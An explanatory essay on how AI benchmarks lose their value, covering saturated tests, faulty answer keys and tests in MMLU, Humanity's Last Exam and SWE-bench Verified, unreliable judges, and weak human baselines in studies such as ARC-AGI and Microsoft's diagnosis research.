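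The chart still appears to track ability well, even where its hours are off. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours, and after rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models in the data.

The longest tasks are more of a problem. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate with task length beyond the roughly 30 hours that the older tasks covered. Another range where it barely rises would make progress look faster than it is, and one where it rises steeply would make progress look slower. Even in the older suite, METR had no usable measured human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common for long tasks.

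### Outgrown cybersecurity tests

The same thing has happened in cybersecurity, where governments want to know how much a model could help an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that older benchmarks consist mostly of narrow puzzles, which models such as Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 now solve easily. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a company that tests security by staging attacks, said that its AI agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater has an interest in calling them useless because he sells an alternative, but his account fits what happened to METR's tasks, some of which are also in cybersecurity.

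Saturation matters more here than in mathematics because these tests are used to judge whether a model is dangerous. A low score on a good test is some evidence that a model is not yet dangerous. Once models score near the maximum, the test can't provide that evidence for any of them, or show whether a new model is slightly or much more dangerous than the last. In July 2026, US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the most advanced models.

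### What a full score still shows

A saturated test is still of some use for most purposes, because it establishes a minimum level of performance. Suppose a system answers all 500 items of a benchmark correctly and none of the items were in its training data. Its error rate on items of that kind is then probably below 0.6%, since a system with a higher rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. But the true rate could be one in 300 or one in a million, and the test does not measure how the system would do on harder items.

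A benchmark that is too easy to rank models may still show that they outperform people. If five models score 99% and a group of people averages 70%, the models are clearly better than those people at those items, though the test doesn't show by how much. If the people average 98%, it is unclear whether the models are better at all. The models could be far ahead on slightly harder problems, and the scores on this test would be the same.

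### Can harder tests keep up?

Writing harder tests works for a while. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimates for recent models became considerably tighter. Five weeks later, Cotra described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

METR cannot easily stay ahead of models by adding longer tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a suite with tasks twice as long stays useful for only 3.6 months more. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which brings the total to $32,000 per task, and each further doubling in length doubles the cost. A 640-hour task would also take a full-time programmer 16 weeks, so models' horizons would double while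 METR was still measuring how long the task takes. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that replacing worn-out test items gets steadily more expensive as models improve. An item separates the best models only if its difficulty is close to their ability, so useful items have to come from a shrinking group of experts. However, their economic model assumes that costs rise faster and faster with difficulty, so it cannot show that they do. Some hard tasks are cheap to set. Factoring a large number can be extremely hard, but anyone can create the problem and its answer by multiplying two primes. Their argument applies best to fields where both the question and the answer need an expert's judgement. They also argue that private organisations will spend too little on good benchmarks,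 because everyone can use the results and whoever pays receives only part of the benefit.

Very long tasks raise another problem that money would not solve. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting months can similarly be divided among a team into pieces of a few weeks each. If so, a model that can reliably do the pieces might manage the whole project, and its horizon could jump from weeks to years without much change in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task and someone usually needs to understand the whole. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project that divides easily would score low and a proof that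 a single mathematician has to think through for a year would score high. Scales without a maximum, such as ratings from direct contests between systems, don't use human time at all.

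## What if the answer key or the judge is wrong?

As test questions get harder, the people who write them are more likely to get the answers wrong. Human judges used instead of an answer key may fail to recognise work that is better than their own.

### How a wrong key favours the weaker system

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and the key is wrong on six of them. A system that solves every item correctly scores 94%. A second system solves only 95% of the sound items, but on five of the six faulty ones it gives the same wrong answer as the key:

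| | Perfect system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the 94 sound items | 94 | 89.3 |
| Points from the 6 faulty items | 0 | 5 |
| Score | 94% | 94.3% |

The worse system scores higher. If a share *e* of the items is faulty, a system's score is (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*, where *a* is its accuracy on the sound items and *m* is how often it agrees with the key on the faulty ones. In this example, the second system outscores the perfect one once *m* exceeds 78%. Luck is unlikely to produce that much agreement, since blind guessing among four options matches a wrong key only a quarter of the time. The system may have learned from a textbook with the same mistakes, or the key itself may have been in its training data.

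Even if no system repeats the key's mistakes, the faulty items hide how good the best systems are. Every system loses six points because of them. That is a small part of the roughly 44 points lost by a system that solves 60% of the sound items, but most of the roughly seven points lost by one that solves 99% of them.

### Clerical errors in MMLU

Most of what researchers know about faulty answer keys comes from audits of published benchmarks. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that models had largely mastered by 2025. The experts first decided whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they checked whether exactly one option was correct and whether the key named that option. They also looked for each question's original source.

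More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault, which gave an estimate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark. A good system could still score above 93.5%, because some of the faulty questions are unclear and it may guess the intended meaning.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sampled questions and a wrong key in about a third. In one item, the suggested way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when the questions were copied from a textbook. In college chemistry, copying errors turned part of a question into option A and cut off the original option D. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing. Such faults have little to do with how hard a subject is, and a careful proofreader could have caught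 many of them.

When Gema and colleagues scored ten leading models only on the virology questions that were sound, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 90%. The ranking also changed, with one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moving from 16th place to joint first. The change in ranking means much less than the rise in accuracy, because only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound. The models in joint first place, at 93%, answered just one more question correctly than those in fifth, at 91%.

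In professional law and formal logic, models' answers matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues think the models may have memorised the answers, as the second system in the example might have. But some of the law questions don't state that they are about the United States, and a model that assumes American law will match the key on those without having seen it.

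The auditors could also be wrong. Three of them labelled the same questions in five subjects, and they agreed almost perfectly on formal logic but noticeably less on virology and human sexuality.

### Bad questions and real mistakes

In older benchmarks, badly written questions are far more common than wrong answers in the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks that the field regarded as saturated. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model got wrong according to the key. They corrected the key where only the answer was wrong, and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory.

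The samples from the fourteen text benchmarks contained 3,062 questions. Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 as badly written and corrected the answers to only 26. One of the removed questions, from a set of grade-school mathematics problems, starts with ten cattle stalls but later has new cows divided among "the twenty stalls". One of the corrected questions states that "you had 14 bags" of cookies and asks how many bags there were, but the answer in the key was two.

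On most of the benchmarks, faulty items caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. The rest were real failures that the faulty items had helped to hide, because researchers assumed that the last few errors on these tests were noise and moved on to harder tests. One question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink" and asks what got full of ink. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

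The method misses any faulty item on which every model agrees with the key. It also favours the models, because it re-examines only the answers marked wrong, and correcting one of those marks can only raise a model's score. To find undeserved points, auditors would also have to check a random sample of the items marked correct.

### Why a hard exam collects wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that models failed, and that filter also lets through questions with a wrong answer key.

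Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and no model ever happens to agree with a wrong key. The share of faulty questions in the finished exam then depends on how good the models are:

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

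The question writers are equally careful in every row, but filtering with better models removes more of the sound questions and leaves the faulty ones. This way of making a hard test therefore gets worse as models improve.

An audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions found about as many errors as this would suggest. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 questions without pictures. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit found published research contradicting about 30% of the official answers and supporting about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule for selecting questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's expert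 reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully. Before the audit, Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, had already offered rewards for reporting errors and removed the errors people found by March 2025.

An answer key that conflicts with the literature may still be right, because published papers contain mistakes and a specialist may know about newer results. But a benchmark cannot fairly penalize a system for agreeing with the published evidence unless the question makes clear why that evidence is mistaken.

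A much larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, combined reviews by outside experts with repeated attempts by several models, and had its own experts make the final decisions. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

Nearly three quarters of the exam's questions were repaired or left unsettled, but they were not all shown to be faulty. Some repairs changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect the score, and others fixed notation. Many of the unsettled questions are in engineering or the humanities, where the team often could not tell whether an answer was right. Wrong answers in the key were still common. Reviewers judged the answer wrong for 37% of the mathematics questions that failed the first check.

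Zhai and colleagues' corrections are sometimes debatable too. One question concerns a way of speeding up a language model, in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The task is to work out how many proposals would be accepted if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly fewer than all, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The team changed it to exactly all, as the theory predicts, but an engineer who has watched such a system run might prefer the original.

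The models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Across the whole exam, most gains were between seven and ten points. The faults had lowered the scores of all seven models with published results, but correcting them did not change the models' ranking.

These gains probably overstate the effect of the errors somewhat. Models helped find the suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the new answers are likely to be ones that models give. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrections would be more convincing if experts who had never seen the models' answers arrived at the same ones.

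### HLE-Diamond

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

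The announcement doesn't estimate how many wrong answers remain in the key, so it is unclear how many of the missing 22 points on reasoning come from the models' mistakes. Two models from different companies might get the same score because the key is wrong on the questions they miss, because those questions are hard, or by coincidence. Comparing their individual answers would help show which explanation is right. The questions are open-ended, so two models that both fail to find the right answer will usually make different mistakes. If they give the same "wrong" answer, an expert should recheck the key, though models trained on similar text can also share a misconception.

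The marking may also be wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a language model decides whether each response is equivalent to the stored answer. That is easy for a number but can be hard for a chemical name or a formula that people can write in several ways.

### Tests that reject working code

A programming benchmark can run the code instead of comparing it with a stored answer, but somebody has to write the tests that the code must pass, and those can also be wrong.

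SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark of this kind for some time. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests, which come from the project's original fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping the ones they considered sound.

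OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

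In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair does not need. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work that nobody had asked for. One original repair fixed three faults, but the benchmark describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

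About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could solve them fairly and the other problems were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%, just above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless passed 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI then tested models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. The models had evidently seen this material in training.

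This is an instance of the second system from the example. A weaker programmer who remembered the original repairs would pass flawed problems that a brilliant programmer who had never seen these projects would fail. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and flaws are probably rarer among the other 362. OpenAI looked for tests that reject good code but not for tests that accept bad code, which would inflate models' scores. It now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions. Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

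### Scoring by similarity to a human answer

A text can have thousands of good translations, so no answer key can list them all. For many years researchers instead measured how similar a machine's translation was to a human translation, called the reference. The best-known measure is BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It counts the single words and the runs of two, three and four words that a translation shares with the reference, and penalises translations that are too short.

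Suppose the translator who writes the answer key translates the French "Il pleut des cordes", meaning it is raining hard, as "It is raining ropes". A system that makes the same mistake gets full marks, while one that correctly writes "It is pouring" gets a very low score because it shares only the words "It is" with the answer key.

The problem remains even if the reference is good. The score measures similarity to the reference, so the human translation that serves as the reference always gets the maximum score. A better translation has to differ from it somewhere, and each difference can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Several references allow for more wordings, but a translation that improves on all of them still gets no credit for the improvement. Newer measures use neural networks to compare meaning instead of exact words. They penalize paraphrases less, but they still reward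 a translation for repeating a mistake in the reference.

Scoring machine translations by their similarity to a human translation did little harm while machines translated much worse than people, because moving closer to the human version nearly always meant getting better. Once a system is about as good as the human translator, the score mostly measures whether it chooses the same words.

People can judge translations directly instead, as they do in the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The organisers include human translations among the machines' entries without telling the judges which is which. In 2019 the judges rated Facebook's English-to-German system above the human translation.

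A later study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), suggests caution about such results. Professional translators read the best entries from the 2020 contest for two language pairs in context and marked every error. The contest's own judges, many of them crowd workers, had rated some systems as equal to or better than the human translations, but the professionals clearly preferred the human translations. These systems are much older than today's language models, so the study does not settle where a human translator would rank now. It does show that less skilled judges can miss the difference between good work and better work. In this case that made the machines look better than they were, but it could also hide a machine's lead over people.

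### Can people recognise work better than their own?

Medicine provides a test of whether experts can still improve on what a machine writes. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped write its marking criteria. The criteria for each conversation list what a good reply should include and avoid, and a language model checks the reply against them.

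In one experiment, physicians who wrote replies without AI scored lower than the models. Other physicians could start from replies written by OpenAI's September 2024 models, and they improved on them. Physicians who started from replies by models released in April 2025 did not.

The physicians may have had nothing useful left to add, made improvements that the criteria did not reward, or seen little reason to rewrite a reply that was already good. Physicians also don't normally write long replies to strangers in a chat window, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were better doctors.

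It does show that experts can sometimes describe better work than they can produce. Physicians wrote the criteria, but the models' replies met more of them than physicians' replies did. Someone can easily list ten things a good reply should mention and still forget three when writing one. But such a list has the same limit as a reference translation, because it gives no credit for a point that none of its writers thought of.

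Other tests rely on experts' judgement instead of a list. In GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with that of a fellow professional, without knowing which is which. The work includes legal briefs, engineering plans and nursing plans. OpenAI recommends this approach to avoid memorised answers and faulty automatic tests, although it takes a lot of experts' time.

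Two experts who judged the same work in GDPval agreed about 71% of the time. We can use this to roughly estimate how reliable each expert is. Suppose one of the two pieces of work in each comparison is truly better, each expert picks it with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 71% when *q* is about 82%.

Under these assumptions, a system whose work was always better would win only 82% of the comparisons. A system whose work was better in 90% of cases would win about 76% (0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 18%). Unreliable judges therefore make a large lead look smaller. They also make a system that is far behind appear to win more often than it should.

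The estimate fails if the experts share a bias, because judges who apply similar standards can agree and all be wrong. For example, if both experts prefer the report with the neater layout, they may nearly always agree and still overlook the better analysis.

### Judging research proposals

Models could do some of the judging, but they do not yet agree well with experts about research. TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model's choice matched the experts' label 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Two of them scored near chance (50%), and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

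With only 92 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about five percentage points. The best model's 60% is only modestly better than guessing, and a score slightly below 50% might be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign of newer models improving at this task, although they have improved greatly at tasks whose answers a program can check.

The experts' labels are also an answer key, and they can be wrong too. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points where it disagreed with them. There is no evidence that this happened, and poor judgement is the simpler explanation for a score near chance. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and see which research turned out to be more useful. That would be expensive, and they might still disagree about what "useful" means.

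### When checking is easier than producing

However, people can often recognise a solution that they could never have found. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. A club chess player cannot invent a grandmaster's combination but can see that it ends in checkmate. If every task were like this, unreliable judges would do little to stop people from noticing superhuman work.

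It holds best where each step or the final result can be checked mechanically. A proof in a formal language such as Lean is the clearest case, because a program can verify every step even if no mathematician could have written the proof. Testers may not need an answer key for such tasks. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. SWE-bench Verified shows how a mechanical check can go wrong when it tests for something slightly different from the task.

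The advantage of checking work over producing it shrinks when a mistake could be anywhere. A lawyer approving a 200-page contract has to read every clause and also look for missing ones, which may take nearly as long as drafting it. Reviewers also need enough time, and a few minutes was not enough for the experts who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam to check questions meant to be among the hardest in their fields.

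Checking is hardest when the result appears late or never. A club player can follow a combination to checkmate, but a quiet move whose benefit appears 30 moves later looks to them like any other quiet move. Chess players can at least finish the game and see who wins. A medical reply or a research proposal seldom gets such a test, so the judge has to rely on the same knowledge they would have used to write it.

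A system can make the judge's work easier by explaining its answer. The ornithologist who mistook a marsh warbler for a swallow might never notice the error alone. But if the system points out that the "swallow" sounds like a blackbird four seconds later, the ornithologist can replay the recording and hear the change. Audits already do something similar when they use disagreements with models to decide which items to check. But a fluent explanation can also persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer, so it has to point to evidence the judge can check independently, such as the recording.

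## How good are the human figures?

A system can answer every item correctly and still seem no better than people if the human score it is compared with is wrong. That score, called the human baseline, comes from a separate experiment, which researchers often run with much less care than their tests of the AI.

### How researchers make a human baseline

Researchers have to decide whom to recruit, what to pay them, how much practice and time to give them, what to let them look up, and how to combine their answers into one number.

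ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has one of the better-documented human baselines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing candidate puzzles on 407 people. They worked alone for 90 minutes in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, after a short tutorial on the interface. They earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Their occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with their results, so a different mix of professions would probably have produced a similar baseline.

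Few benchmark makers give this much detail, and many never test people. *HumanVQA* audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and found a human baseline in only 49. One of those 49 stated a time limit, and one stated the screen resolution. Without the time limit, a reader can't tell whether someone who misread a small label had ten seconds or ten minutes to look at it. Some human figures don't come from people doing the task, such as the perplexity of 12 that researchers extrapolated from models' results.

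*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) uses measurement theory, the study of how to turn things like test answers into meaningful numbers, to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. The paper condenses these recommendations into a checklist and applies it to 115 published baselines. It concludes that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and models.

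Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications those people had and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as experts' judgement. These rules make it easier to spot a weak baseline, such as one based on three tired graduate students, but they do not improve it.

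### Why five experts are too few

Suppose five experts average 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (roughly the typical distance of one expert's score from the average). A model scores 90%. It looks better than the experts, but five other experts might have scored higher or lower.

The standard error of the experts' average is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, rather than the 1.96 used for a large sample, because five scores are too few to estimate precisely how much experts vary. The interval is therefore 80 ± 12.4, or about 68% to 92%. The true average for experts of this kind could plausibly be 91%, so the researchers can't conclude that the model is better.

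They can't call the model and the experts equal either. Their best estimate still puts the model ten points ahead, but people who repeat the result can easily turn "no significant difference" into "about the same", which can hide a real lead. In this example, two more experts might have been enough to establish the lead. With seven people and the same average and spread, the interval would be 71% to 89%, which excludes the model's score. A careful comparison would need a few more experts because the model's own score is also uncertain, especially on a short test.

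If experts' scores vary as much as this sample suggests, about one in six would score above 90%, so testing more experts would not show that the model beats the best of them.

### One person, a majority or anyone at all

How researchers combine people's answers can matter more than how many people they test. Suppose three people attempt every item, each with an independent 70% chance of solving it, and a model scores 90% on the same items.

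| An item counts as solved if | Calculation | Human score | The model appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| one given person solves it | 0.7 | 70% | far ahead |
| at least two of the three solve it | 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 78% | ahead |
| any of the three solves it | 1 − 0.3³ | 97% | behind |

The people gave the same answers in every row. The 97% figure shows that people can solve nearly all the items, but no individual scored that high, and the model scored much higher than each of the three people. If the model also had three attempts and its errors were independent, at least one attempt would succeed on 99.9% of the items.

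In practice, people's errors are not independent, because some items are hard for everyone. If each person solves half the items 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, the individual average is still 70%, but the share of items that at least one of three people solves falls from 97% to 94%, which would still be high enough to hide the model's lead.

Chollet and colleagues made sure that at least two people had solved each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 sets used for scoring, but this doesn't mean that people typically score 100%. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted among all the candidate puzzles and 66% among those in the finished benchmark. When the researchers aggregated the results by puzzle, the success rate was 75%. A model that solved 80% of the puzzles would beat the typical participant but appear to be 20 points behind people if readers took the human score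 to be 100%.

The 100% figure follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles, and even a very hard benchmark could have the same figure. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, the probability that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 62%. Most such puzzles would therefore qualify as solvable by humans, even though four in five people would fail them.

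The individual success rates may be too low, however. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a puzzle and moved on counted as failing it. Participants earned $5 per solved puzzle, which gave them a reason to skip hard ones. With more patience, they might have solved more than 66%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the ceiling at human level

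The next version of the benchmark replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores each level as (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions the system takes and *h* is a human reference number. A system that needs twice as many actions as the reference gets 25%. Only moves in the game count, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing credit. The human players, by contrast, had to finish a whole game within 30 minutes.

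To find *h*, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game once. For each level, it ranked the people who finished from fewest actions to most and set *h* to the upper median, which is third place when four or five people finish. People who never finished the level did not affect *h*.

Suppose five of the ten participants finish a level, taking 28, 29, 30, 40 and 60 actions, which makes the reference 30. These five would score about 115%, 107%, 100%, 56% and 25% under the rule for AI systems, and the other five would score zero. The ten scores average 40%, which is what a system as good as the average participant would get on a scale where 100% stands for human performance.

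The foundation chose the upper median to represent strong play without depending on one exceptional player, which is reasonable as long as readers know about it. According to the paper's summary, humans can solve 100% of the games while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, but the summary does not make clear that these figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of ten people completed each game, and the AI figure is an average efficiency score. The gap at the time was far too large for this mismatch to explain, but it could affect whether a better system appears to be ahead of people or behind them.

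The payments may have made the reference too lenient. Participants received $5 for each game they completed and nothing extra for using few actions, so some probably took more actions than they needed.

Scores are also capped. On each level, a system gets no further credit for efficiency beyond 1.15 times the human reference, and its score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. A system that finished every level in half as many actions as the reference would get the same total as one that only matched it. The foundation introduced the cap because a single exploit, such as finishing a 20-action level in two, could otherwise distort the average. This suits a benchmark meant to measure how far AI is from human level. To measure performance above human level, researchers would have to look at the action counts themselves.

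### Doctors with and without reference books

Microsoft's research on medical diagnosis shows how much test conditions can change a human baseline. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The diagnostician, a doctor or an AI system, starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests until ready to name the disease. A language model with access to the case file supplies the findings, and another grades the diagnosis.

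Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors with different roles, including one who looks for evidence against the leading theory. It diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly with low medical testing costs, and its most accurate version diagnosed 85.5% correctly. The 21 physicians who took part averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%.

These physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but few doctors would accept their working conditions for a difficult case. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because the physicians could have found the published cases and copied the answers. They had no time limit per case, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged haste. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

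The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the main AI results cover all 304. This difference probably didn't give the AI systems an advantage, because they tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that included physicians with reference materials. The Korean news story *"Better Than a Doctor"* (Park, 2026) reports that generalists were right 22% of the time without references and 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, while Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, was right 83% of the time. References therefore reduced the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. It was almost four times as accurate as generalists without references and, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), more than twice as accurate as those with them. On cases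 from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The AI kept its lead under the fairer conditions, but the choice of doctors still matters. Park relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors in the study were generalists, whereas hospitals normally refer such cases to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues had already asked in 2025 whether an AI system should be compared with a single physician or with a hospital's whole mix of generalists and specialists.

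The preprint's data suggest how much this could matter. The physicians made 764 diagnoses of the 56 cases, or about 14 per case. If each diagnosis had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one of the 14 would be right in 96% of cases, which is more than MAI-DxO achieved. The true share is probably well below that, since some cases would be too hard for almost any generalist. A real team would also have to recognise the correct diagnosis among the wrong ones. The studies are good evidence that the system diagnoses these hard cases better than a generalist working alone, but they don't show how it compares with a hospital team.

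### When the human figure is too low

A low human baseline makes a system look superhuman when it may only have beaten people who were badly prepared, badly paid or in a hurry. Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two benchmarks of language understanding on which models had already passed the human score. They object that systems often took the full test while people took only a small part of it. Reports also left out details such as what the people were paid. Someone who is paid a few cents per answer earns more by hurrying, and their careless mistakes lower the human score.

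In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) describes a study by Ayers and colleagues, who collected 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public's questions and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies to be good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. Collins thinks that in such studies the poor quality of the human replies is often more striking than the quality of the AI.

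Doctors who answer strangers on Reddit probably write less carefully than they would to their own patients, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT 3.5 gave better advice than a doctor could. The result still matters to people who post there, because they would otherwise get those replies. A baseline can therefore be too low for judging doctors' ability but still be the right one for deciding which source to use.

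A weak baseline can also lead people to dismiss a true result. Sceptics had good reason to distrust the 20% figure in Microsoft's preprint, because the physicians could not look anything up. But the later study showed that MAI-DxO did have a real advantage over generalists.

### What makes a comparison fair?

Psychologists have long faced this problem with children and animals, who may know something and fail to show it. They therefore distinguish performance from competence, which is close to what AI researchers call capability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to comparisons between humans and machines. For example, a person might recognise an object in a picture but be unable to say so because the list of permitted answers lacks the right word.

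Firestone discusses three ways to make comparisons "species-fair", with examples from image recognition. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, such as the blurred edges of our vision. They can give people the machine's limitations, such as a fixed list of labels. Or they can give each side a version of the task that suits it. The guessing game gave people a machine's limitation by making them predict fragments of words, and part of the models' lead disappeared when the researchers counted only whole words. Using the same format for both sides can therefore create a gap as well as remove one.

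Lampinen's work on nested sentences concerns instructions. A few examples in the prompt were enough for models to match or beat trained people. Lampinen also reanalysed the earlier human data and found that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them. The original comparison was between people who had practised and models making a first attempt.

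The people's training taught them the task, so it is fair to give the model examples in its prompt, even if its new score then no longer shows what it could already do. A study should help both sides if it measures what each can do once it understands the task, and neither if it measures untrained ability. Lampinen's prompt contained much less material than the people's training, but the help doesn't have to be identical, because a model may not need the repeated practice that a person does.

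In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner observes that critics have questioned machines' performance in great detail but have paid very little attention to how researchers choose and score the human performance used for comparison. He uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A critic makes this mistake when comparing a model's blunders with the performance of an imaginary person who never gets tired or misreads a question.

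The obvious remedy is to test real people on the same items as the AI, which is one of the main recommendations of *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022). The paper also recommends following ordinary practice in psychology by collecting information beyond the scores, such as participants' own accounts of the task. Researchers can then learn that a participant misunderstood the instructions, which they couldn't tell from a wrong answer alone.

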